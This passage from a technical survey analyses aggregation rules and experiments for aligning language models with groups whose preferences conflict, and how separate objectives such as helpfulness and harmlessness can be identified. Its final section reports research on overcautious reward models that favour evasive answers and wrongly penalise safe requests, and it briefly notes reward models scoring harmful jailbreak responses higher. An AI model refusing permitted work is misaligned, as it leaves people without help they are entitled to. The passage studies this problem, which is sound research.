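A developer could also postpone choosing a rule. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting group preferences as objectives and looks for Pareto-optimal policies. In the example, the developer would still have to choose among A, C and all their mixtures.

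### Objections to the worst-off rule

The most basic objection to the worst-off rule is that comparisons don't show which group is worst off, because the zero point of each group's rewards is arbitrary. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. They conclude that this result rules out the worst-off rule, and they recommend the average instead.

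The Pell Grant example shows how an arbitrary zero point can make the worst-off rule produce a bad result. Suppose a response without the grant information is worth 0 to everyone, while a response with it is worth −1 to high-income students, for whom it is a nuisance. The rule then favors leaving the information out, because nobody gets less than 0 that way.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to MOPO) offers a remedy. For each prompt, it subtracts from each group's reward the highest penalised value that the group could get from its own policy. The rule then minimises the largest shortfall from that value. In the Pell Grant example, ignoring the KL penalty, showing the information leaves high-income students 1 short and omitting it leaves low-income students 10 short, so the chatbot should show it if it must do one or the other.

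Subtracting this quantity largely answers the objection about zero points. The constants cancel, so every set of Bradley-Terry rewards that fits the data leads to the same policy. The proof by Shirali and colleagues doesn't apply, because it covers rules that combine the groups' rewards for one response at a time, and the subtracted quantity depends on the rewards for all responses. The rule still compares the sizes of different groups' shortfalls, so it needs a common scale, as the average does.

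Wang and colleagues also use the fact that the worst-off rule, like the worst-objective rule, amounts to a weighted sum under the least favourable weights. In the A/B/C example, with 80% of people in group 1, the worst-off rule is the same as an equally weighted average of the two groups. MPO finds such weights by combining policies already trained for single groups, so it needs no further reinforcement learning.

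Another objection is that the worst-off rule can leave most people worse off to help a few. If group 2 in the A/B/C example were one person in a hundred, the rule would still select the coin flip. Compared with always writing A, 99 people would each lose 0.4 so that one person could gain 0.4. The usual reply is that a minority shouldn't get a bad model just because it is small, and Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to an egalitarian principle from social choice theory. This is a value judgement that no experiment can settle.

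The Pell Grant example is an argument against pooling the two income groups. It doesn't support the worst-off rule, because with a separate reward function for each group, the ordinary average would already favour showing the information. The worst-off rule makes a difference when a minority would lose under the average even after the developer has counted how strongly everyone feels.

The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting a group in two doesn't change the average if each half keeps its share of the group's weight. But it can change the result under the worst-off rule, because one half may have more unusual preferences than the group as a whole.

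Consensus and malfare avoid the zero-point problem by using satisfactory levels, but comparisons don't reveal these levels either, so someone would have to ask people what they find acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

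Chua and colleagues interpret this as agreement that picking a single winner would hide. However, people accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgement had been random and independent with that probability of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The 79% is therefore not evidence that different groups accept different answers. The study does show that people often accept several answers, which is encouraging for consensus.

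### Experiments with constructed groups

In all the main experiments on these rules, researchers constructed the groups from objectives or had a language model play the users, rather than using groups of real people.

In their smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two groups. The majority, which accounted for 80% of the comparisons, preferred reviews that a sentiment classifier rated positive, and the minority preferred shorter ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This is a two-objective problem in which each group stands for one objective, and it is easy because the same review can satisfy both.

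Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and simulated two groups of users by giving GPT-4 different preference prompts. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

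The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose each trained model's responses over the original model's. The first number in each cell is for the group that is the majority in the unequal data.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
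| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF is 10 to 15 points ahead for the minority in the unequal data. But the paper describes training MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups, so the middle column is a fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead of that column in all six cases, mostly by one to three points and once by eight. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Much of the apparent benefit may come from balanced data.

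Mukherjee and colleagues compared MaxMin-RLHF with SharedRep-RLHF on data in which the worst-off group is also a small minority. SharedRep-RLHF keeps MaxMin-RLHF's worst-off rule but gives each group its own weights on shared features. The researchers assumed in their experiments that group membership was known.

Each group was defined by how it weighted the objectives. For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority put 30% of the weight on brevity and 70% on positive sentiment. For school mathematics problems, both groups put 20% of the weight on correctness. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on teaching through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

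| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF was ahead once the minority reached 15%. Its score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, a change far larger than the reported margins of at most 0.004. Training runs probably vary much more than those margins, so the exact share at which MaxMin-RLHF moves ahead is uncertain.

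The theory behind SharedRep-RLHF seems to understate the error for very small groups. Its error bound for each group shrinks as the total amount of data grows, whereas the bound for MaxMin-RLHF shrinks only as the group's own data grows. But if a group has made only one comparison, its weights remain largely unknown no matter how much data the majority provides. The bound that Zhong and colleagues proved for a similar model includes a term for this uncertainty.

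Xiong and Singh tested consensus with two groups, each defined only by a target set. One target set required a p-norm of the rewards, with $p = 0.5$, to reach a certain level, and the other required a minimum for each objective. They compared MOPO with a variant of max-min RLHF that trained on the lowest of three numbers: the two rewards and a weighted sum of their square roots. The table gives the distance to the target, so lower is better. The first weight is for harmlessness.

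| Weights | Humour: MOPO | Humour: max-min variant | Helpfulness: MOPO | Helpfulness: max-min variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.408 | 0.992 | 0.230 | 1.073 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.577 | 1.171 | 0.052 | 0.123 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.015 | 0.261 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.619 | 1.342 | 0.067 | 0.204 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.406 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

MOPO won seven of the ten comparisons. The max-min variant won the other three, at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) for harmlessness and humour, and at (0.9, 0.1) for harmlessness and helpfulness. The max-min variant's reward left out the levels that the groups required, so it trained for a different goal than the one evaluated.

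The helpfulness columns effectively test one group, because the second group required only that both rewards be at least zero, and the first group's target set already excludes negative rewards. MOPO's distances are therefore within 0.001 of those in the single-group test with the same weights. In the humour test, the second group required at least 1 on both objectives, and adding it made a difference at the most unequal weights.

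### Finding groups without labels

These rules require a reward function for each group, but a developer may not know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data that comes from several unknown sources. It starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
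2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.

A few informative choices can be enough to identify a person's group. Suppose the groups have weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and each pair has one response that is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 1 on harmlessness. People in each group choose the response their weights favour 88% of the time, so with the correct reward models, assigning people based on three such choices puts 4% in the wrong group. In the Tulu2-7B experiment, the method assigned every user correctly after four rounds, though the users were simulated and the researchers had specified that there were two groups.

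The method doesn't require group labels, but it does require a record of which choices came from the same person. Without that record, an even split in the choices is ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether such disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or indifference that a forced choice hides.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for asking people about three responses at a time. The previous section described two populations whose pairwise votes all split evenly. One full ranking from each person would distinguish these populations, even if nobody answered twice.

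A developer who only needs the average reward can use less information. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reliably rank responses even by average reward, but two choices from each person are enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people. They use this variance to correct DPO. If one response is better by 1 on helpfulness, its reward advantage is 2 for one group and 0 for the other, an average of 1. From this average, ordinary DPO predicts that the response gets 73% of votes, but it actually gets 69.0%. The corrected formula predicts 68.6%.

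In "Distributional Preference Learning", Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's judgements. They tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic collected from real annotators. When they pooled the two sets and hid which comparisons came from which, the responses themselves explained 53% of the variation, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

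They then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom of its estimated range lowered this to 13%, but reduced accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't show who disagrees with whom, so a developer can't use it to find the worst-off group.

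P3L, a method for robot control and driving presented in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026), also works without knowing who gave each piece of feedback. It represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behaviour from the preferred one in every comparison. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, reduces these differences to a few directions. A new user answers some questions, and P3L gives more weight to the directions that predict the answers. It then trains a policy for that user instead of finding one policy for everyone.

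The users were simulated, and each cared about a single objective. The table shows how well the reward models predicted new choices.

| Task | One reward model | P3L without identities | P3L with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Robot arm reaching for goals | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot, four tasks | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

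Better predictions didn't always lead to better behaviour. In a kitchen with two tasks, P3L without identities predicted 90% of choices, but the robot did what the user wanted only 33% of the time, compared with 83% when P3L had identities. With four tasks, the success rates were 5% without identities and 66% with them.

P3L may work without voters' identities partly because it uses their votes so little. Reversing a vote only flips the sign of a difference, and principal component analysis ignores the sign except for its effect on the average difference, which is close to zero when two equal groups disagree. The version without identities also learns its representation of behaviour without using the votes, so its directions describe how behaviours differ, which may not be what people disagree about. The directions also don't show how many people are on each side.

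## What would make two preferences about text separate objectives

Principal component analysis always returns some directions, and a regression on helpfulness and harmlessness scores always returns two weights. The fact that a method produces a list of objectives is therefore weak evidence that people have those objectives. There are at least four tests of whether two criteria are separate:

1. The criteria rank some pair of responses differently.
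2. They conflict among the best achievable responses, so a developer has to give up some of one to get more of the other.
3. People can judge responses on one criterion without the other affecting their judgement.
4. The data single out these criteria from other ways of dividing up the same preferences.

### Where the tests disagree

The first test is easy to pass. Word count and character count rank some responses differently, because a response with fewer words can have more characters, yet nobody would train a separate reward model for each. Failing the test is more informative. If two criteria rank every pair of responses the same way, the same response comes first on both and under any positive weighting of the two.

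The correlation between two preferences doesn't settle the second test, because it depends on which responses one looks at. In an invented example, a model answers a physics question, and annotators score the answers for precision and readability.

| Answer | Precision | Readability | How often the reference model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 33% |
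| Good | 0.6 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Written for specialists | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Written for beginners | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% |

The correlation between the two scores depends on which answers the model writes. Across the reference model's answers it is 0.96, so a developer might conclude that one score is enough. After training on equal weights, it falls to 0.14 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to −0.99 at $\beta = 0.02$, where the policy writes almost nothing but the last two answers. The two scores ranked those answers in opposite order before training too, but the reference model hardly ever wrote them.

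Two criteria can also pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose someone asks which bus goes to the airport, and answers are scored for accuracy and brevity. A long answer gets (0.8, 0.2), a medium one (0.5, 0.5) and a one-word guess (0.2, 0.8), so these answers gain on one criterion exactly what they lose on the other. But an answer that names only the right bus gets (1, 1) and dominates them all. If the reference model writes that answer 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time, the weights still matter at $\beta = 0.1$, where the trained policy names the bus 60% of the time with equal weights and 27% of the time with weights of (0.9, 0.1). At $\beta = 0.02$ it does so more than 99.9% of the time with either set of weights, so the weights stop mattering once optimisation is strong enough.

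Criteria that conflict may still fail the third test. Suppose annotators who compare responses for harmlessness inevitably give some credit for helpfulness, so the reward model learns harmlessness plus half of helpfulness. A developer who gives this model and a helpfulness reward model weights of 0.5 each then trains with true weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, or 0.6 and 0.4 after normalising. Spelling and factual accuracy probably pass the third test but don't conflict, since people can check one without thinking about the other and a single response can be perfect on both.

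### The argument from a single verdict

Someone who doubts that text has separate objectives could argue as follows:

1. A rater who compares two responses gives one overall verdict.
2. A single reward function can represent any consistent set of verdicts.
3. Helpfulness, harmlessness and the rest are therefore only features of that one reward.

The first premise describes how developers usually collect data, but raters can do more than pick one of two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* proposes also letting them call the options equivalent or incomparable. The paper argues that a rater's indecision is a useful signal because it shows where objectives conflict. Developers often treat it as a mistake and discard the pair.

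Raters can also give reasons. Peng, Sun and colleagues (*Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which they preferred on each feature, such as colour or smell, and which features mattered to their choice. The method assumes any feature a person leaves out didn't matter for that pair. It then swaps the two mushrooms' values on that feature and adds the result as a new comparison with the same winner. In simulations, the method learned an accurate reward function from fewer comparisons than were needed with overall preferences alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered.

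A study with 36 participants gave similar results. The 12 who answered all three kinds of question did not take significantly longer than the 12 who gave only overall verdicts, although a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. More importantly, the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the study shows that people can report on features they have been told to value, but not that their own preferences are divided into features.

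Peng and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their assumptions, that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any preference about bounciness, colour or size. They did not measure how common this is. Something similar could happen with text. Many people would like a joke in a wedding toast but dislike the same joke in a letter of condolence. For them, humour is not an objective on which a higher score is always better, though a fitting tone might be.

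An overall verdict also doesn't show why one response was preferred. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied AI judges that write a critique of two responses before picking the better one. Even strong models often picked the right response for reasons that didn't match those of human annotators, as in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts. People may be more consistent than these judges, but with only two possible verdicts, very different reasons can easily lead to the same one.

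The second premise is close to Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what "consistent" has to mean for this to be true. Under their interpretation of the hypothesis, a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

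- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go in circles.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a coin flip between X and Z is better than a coin flip between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two sequences of events multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

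The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, and they are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened. A reward model that scores the whole response meets this condition. The fifth matters when each step must have its own reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward of this kind. For example, a reward that depends on one word at a time can't favour all-British and all-American spelling equally while penalising a mixture.

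Raters who call two responses incomparable violate the completeness axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a reward function rules out incomparable values, such as happiness and justice on some ethical views.

Independence fails for an ordinary goal. Suppose a developer wants as much helpfulness as possible, provided that harmlessness averages at least 0.4. The developer then prefers the hedged answer B, which scores (0.4, 0.4), to the full answer A, which scores (1, 0), because A breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with the refusal C, the mixture with A averages (0.5, 0.5) and the mixture with B averages (0.2, 0.7). Both respect the limit, so the developer now prefers the mixture with A, which is more helpful. No single reward can produce this reversal, because if B has a higher reward than A, mixing both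 equally with C can't change their order. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which a limit violates continuity. *Scalar reward is not enough* adds the example of people with strict priorities, who would not accept any increase in harm, however much help it brought.

A single reward can help find the best policy here, but it doesn't represent the developer's preferences. The best policy within the developer's limit writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and it maximises the equally weighted sum. Always writing A also maximises that sum, even though it breaks the limit.

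Roijers and colleagues are more concerned with whether anyone can write the single reward down. To convert several objectives into one, the developer has to choose a function that turns a reward vector into a number, then define a reward whose expected total equals that number. In the unknown weights and decision support scenarios, the developer can't choose the function before training. Defining the reward can be very difficult when the function is non-linear, because the converted rewards from separate time steps no longer add up to the converted total. With a non-linear function, for example, the owner of a mining company might prefer a site with a little of two minerals to richer sites with only one.

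The second premise is nevertheless true for one person whose ranking of individual responses is complete and has no cycles. There are finitely many responses up to a given length, so one could number them from worst to best and use the numbers as rewards.

Even then, the third step doesn't follow. The premises give one reward function per person and occasion, and these functions can differ. If a developer serves only one person with fixed priorities, dividing that person's reward into helpfulness and harmlessness only changes how the reward is written. The division becomes useful when the developer also has to serve someone with other priorities, or the same person in a medical product and a game. If all of their reward functions are combinations of the same two scores, the developer can reuse the scores with new weights. This defence depends on having the right two scores, which is the subject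 of the fourth test.

### Why the same choices fit different objectives

PReF and LoRe, the methods that learn reward functions and personal weights together, give user $u$ a reward of $w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the base scores. Take any invertible matrix $R$, replace the scores with $R\phi$, and change the weights to match:

$$\big((R^{-1})^{\top} w_u\big) \cdot \big(R\,\phi(x,y)\big) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

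Every user's reward for every response stays the same, so the predicted choices do too. Collecting more choices can't distinguish the two versions, because both fit any dataset equally well.

When there is a single base score, only its scale and sign are ambiguous. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a model in which experts share one reward function and differ in how far their choices follow it. Flipping the sign of the reward and of every expert's parameter leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, the model predicts the same choices whether everyone likes a score for length or everyone dislikes a score for brevity.

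With two base scores, the ambiguity affects what the objectives are. The next table describes two users first by helpfulness and harmlessness, and then by the sum and difference of these scores.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score of C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| User 1's weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
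| User 2's weights | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Either pair of scores gives user 1 rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and gives user 2 the same rewards in reverse order. But the first pair suggests that the users disagree about the importance of both objectives, while the second suggests that they agree completely about one and have opposite views on the other.

The change also affects the second test. On helpfulness and harmlessness, none of the three responses dominates another. On sum and difference, A scores (1, 1) and dominates both B and C. The conflict is now in the weights, because user 2 has a negative weight on the difference and so wants less of it. Whether two objectives conflict therefore depends on how one divides the preferences into objectives and which direction counts as better.

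Eldagla and colleagues show that one can't reliably name a learned objective by the common method of comparing a base function with a direction that represents a concept, such as confidence. A suitable $R$ can give this similarity any value without changing any predictions. They therefore interpret only quantities that don't depend on $R$, such as a user's total reward function. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar limit. Under its assumptions, one can separate the factors that matter to everyone from those that matter only to some people, but can recover the shared factors only as a block, up to an invertible transformation.

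### What breaks the tie

The most direct solution is to collect separate labels for each objective. B is less harmful than A, but A scores higher on both the sum and the difference. If annotators compare A and B for harmlessness alone, they will choose B, which shows that neither the sum nor the difference is the harmlessness score.

Such labels are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, so this solution depends on the third test. It also depends on which prompts the labels cover. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the type of prompt and the objective are perfectly correlated. A model trained on these data could learn to recognise a type of prompt instead of how to weigh an objective. To study this effect, the paper varies the correlation from perfect to none.

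Naming objectives after fitting them is less reliable. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as repetition, and used each model's pairs to find a direction for that concept. For six concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical. For repetition it was −0.25, so a response that scored as more repetitive on one model's direction would tend to score as less repetitive on the other's. Directions from two halves of the same model's pairs had an average similarity of about 0.95, so the disagreement between models was not just noise.

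Requiring non-negative weights, as LoRe does, rules out the sum and the difference in the example, because user 2 would need a weight of −0.4. But it doesn't leave only one possibility. One could use each user's own reward function as a base function:

$$\psi_1 = 0.9\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2, \qquad \psi_2 = 0.1\,r_1 + 0.9\,r_2.$$

User 1 then has weights of (1, 0) and user 2 has weights of (0, 1). These weights are non-negative and sum to one for each user, and they fit the choices exactly as well as weights on helpfulness and harmlessness do.

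According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, letting raters answer "incomparable" gives more information about the objectives. In its model, raters tend to prefer the response with the higher total score, and to call two responses incomparable when each is much better than the other on a different objective. With two objectives, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two score differences and on how far apart those differences are. Comparing A with C gives differences of 1 and −1, which add up to zero but are far apart, so "incomparable" is likely.

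With enough varied comparisons, these answers identify the two objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. For example, raters who are very sensitive to small conflicts between $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ would give the same answers as raters who are less sensitive to the larger conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations fit the answers equally well. These results are theorems about idealised raters, and real raters may also answer "incomparable" because they are tired or the prompt is unclear.

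The remaining option is to require the objectives to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles in the space of features. This isn't enough by itself, because rotating a pair of orthogonal directions gives another orthogonal pair. The penalty that PReF puts on long weight vectors, which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced to settle the scale, doesn't solve the problem either, because rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length.

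*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule for choosing among the rotations. Its Decomposed Reward Models start from a fixed model that turns each response into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis, which P3L also uses, then gives directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the differences vary along them. Each direction becomes a reward function, or "head", without further training.

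This does break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the embedding consists of just these two scores, and the differences vary equally on both, with a correlation of $\rho$. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal directions of the two criteria are their sum, with variance $1 + \rho$, and their difference, with variance $1 - \rho$, so the method would return the sum and difference whenever the criteria are correlated at all. If $\rho = 0$, every direction has the same variance and the method cannot single out any of them. The result also depends on units. With $\rho = 0.5$, tripling the helpfulness scores changes the first direction from equal weights on the two criteria to weights of about 0.98 on helpfulness and 0.18 on harmlessness.

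Luo and colleagues also give a derivation linking these directions to ordinary reward-model training. They approximate the model's probability of the rejected response as one half plus an unspecified constant times the difference in reward. The constant is −1/4, and with a negative constant the only solution to the final equation is a reward function that is zero everywhere. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

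They tested 100 heads on two benchmarks that separate preferences into categories. RPR's categories include humour and scientific rigour, and RewardBench's include safety and reasoning. For each category, they weighted the heads using 5 example comparisons on RPR and 15 on RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy on each benchmark with two underlying reward models.

| Method | RPR, Gemma 2B | RPR, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Llama 3 8B |
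|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| 100 random heads (uniform) | 84.8% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| 100 random heads (Gaussian) | 77.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| 100 decomposed heads | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The decomposed heads did best in every column. The single head had no examples to adapt to, so the random heads are the fairer comparison. The decomposed heads beat the better set of random heads by 1.7 to 5.6 percentage points. On RPR with Gemma, more than two thirds of the improvement over the single head came from having many directions to choose from, even random ones.

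Individual heads did not match named criteria one to one. With Gemma, the same head was the best of the 100 at predicting preferences about humour (96.4%, against 69.0% for the single trained head) and tied for the best on user-friendliness (79.8% against 50.6%). Another was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Picking the best head on the same examples used to score it makes these figures higher than they would be on new data. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each head measured. They could predict choices without knowing this, because any set of directions that covers the same space can represent the same preferences.

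## Evidence on helpfulness, harmlessness and other text criteria

The most direct way to define an objective is to collect separate labels for each criterion, and several teams have done so. Their data and experiments give some evidence on whether two criteria favour the same responses, whether judges can tell the criteria apart, and what happens when a model trains on both.

### Ratings that rise and fall together

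For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes: correctness (including all the relevant facts without errors), coherence (clarity and consistency), complexity (intellectual depth) and verbosity (amount of detail). For the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used mostly stronger models to write the responses and had each response rated by at least three annotators instead of one. The table shows how each attribute correlated with helpfulness.

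| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, the squared correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.889, so the best straight-line prediction from correctness leaves about 11% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained. The typical error of that prediction is about 0.42 points on the five-point scale. In HelpSteer, 27% of the variance was unexplained.

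Even the 11% may be noise. Two annotators' agreement on the helpfulness of a response was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat that as the reliability of one rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. Two independent panels of three rating the same quality would then correlate at about 0.92, which is less than the 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness. The correlation between the two attributes can be higher because the same people rated both, and someone who was too generous about correctness was probably too generous about helpfulness as well. These ratings are therefore weak evidence that annotators could judge the two separately.

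Coherence adds almost nothing to correctness as a predictor of helpfulness. In HelpSteer, correctness alone explained 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and all four attributes together explained 73.0%.

HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943 does not show whether helpfulness and correctness conflict after training. In the invented physics example, the correlation between precision and readability went from 0.96 to −0.99 as training concentrated on the best answers. HelpSteer2's figure also pools responses to different prompts, which can hide a conflict between criteria within each prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy question score (4, 3) and (3, 4) on two criteria, and two responses to a hard question score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The overall correlation is 0.8, although for each question a gain on one criterion comes with an equal loss on the other.

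Correlations also change with the model that writes the responses. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2, probably because most responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that this also made correctness a stronger predictor. Less noise in the ratings could have had the same effect.

At the other extreme, verbosity is barely correlated with helpfulness. Noise can't explain this, since correcting for it by the same method only raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.07. But a low correlation doesn't show that verbosity is a separate objective. People may want long answers to some questions and short ones to others, and these preferences can cancel out in the average. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about creativity and humour, whose ratings in the earlier Open Assistant dataset had correlations of 0.34 and −0.10 with quality.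 Creativity can improve a story, but it doesn't help a model sort texts into categories.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate conversations. Crowdworkers asked for ordinary assistance in the helpfulness conversations and tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour in the harmlessness ones, where the response they picked as more harmful counted as rejected. The researchers trained each preference model on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of helpfulness comparisons from 100% to 0% in steps of 10%, with harmlessness comparisons making up the rest.

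Models trained on only one kind of preference data did far worse than chance (50%) on the other, so they must have systematically given higher scores to the responses that the other group of annotators rejected.

A model trained on helpfulness misjudges harmlessness because, when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one. A model trained on harmlessness also misjudges ordinary requests, where neither response is likely to do any harm. This is probably because its training data contained only conversations in which an evasive answer was better, so it learned to prefer evasive answers everywhere.

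A more recent study of the same data supports this reading. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, each on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons or both. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of response pairs from RewardBench.

| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
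|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the model should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Safe requests a model might wrongly refuse | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Ordinary instructions | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Instructions with a tempting but wrong answer | 23% | 74% | 21% |

The pairs in the third row involve hardly any harm, yet the harmlessness models got 82% of them wrong, so these models had learned to do more than penalize harm. In the fourth row they did much better than the helpfulness models, perhaps because they had learned to penalize answers that look helpful.

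Training on both kinds of data did not lower accuracy on ordinary instructions, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points on requests the model should refuse and by 27 on safe requests that it might wrongly refuse. The loss was therefore largest where the model had to determine which criterion mattered more. On average over these two kinds of request, the mixed models were right 75% of the time, compared with 51% or 52% for models trained on one criterion.

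Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the drop in performance differently. On helpfulness tests, the mixed models retained 57% of the correct choices made by at least one single-criterion model, and on harmlessness tests they retained 62%. These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, which is 50% for a model that guesses on a test with two options.

For each criterion, the researchers also picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that criterion's data. The two sets overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons as a percentage of all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

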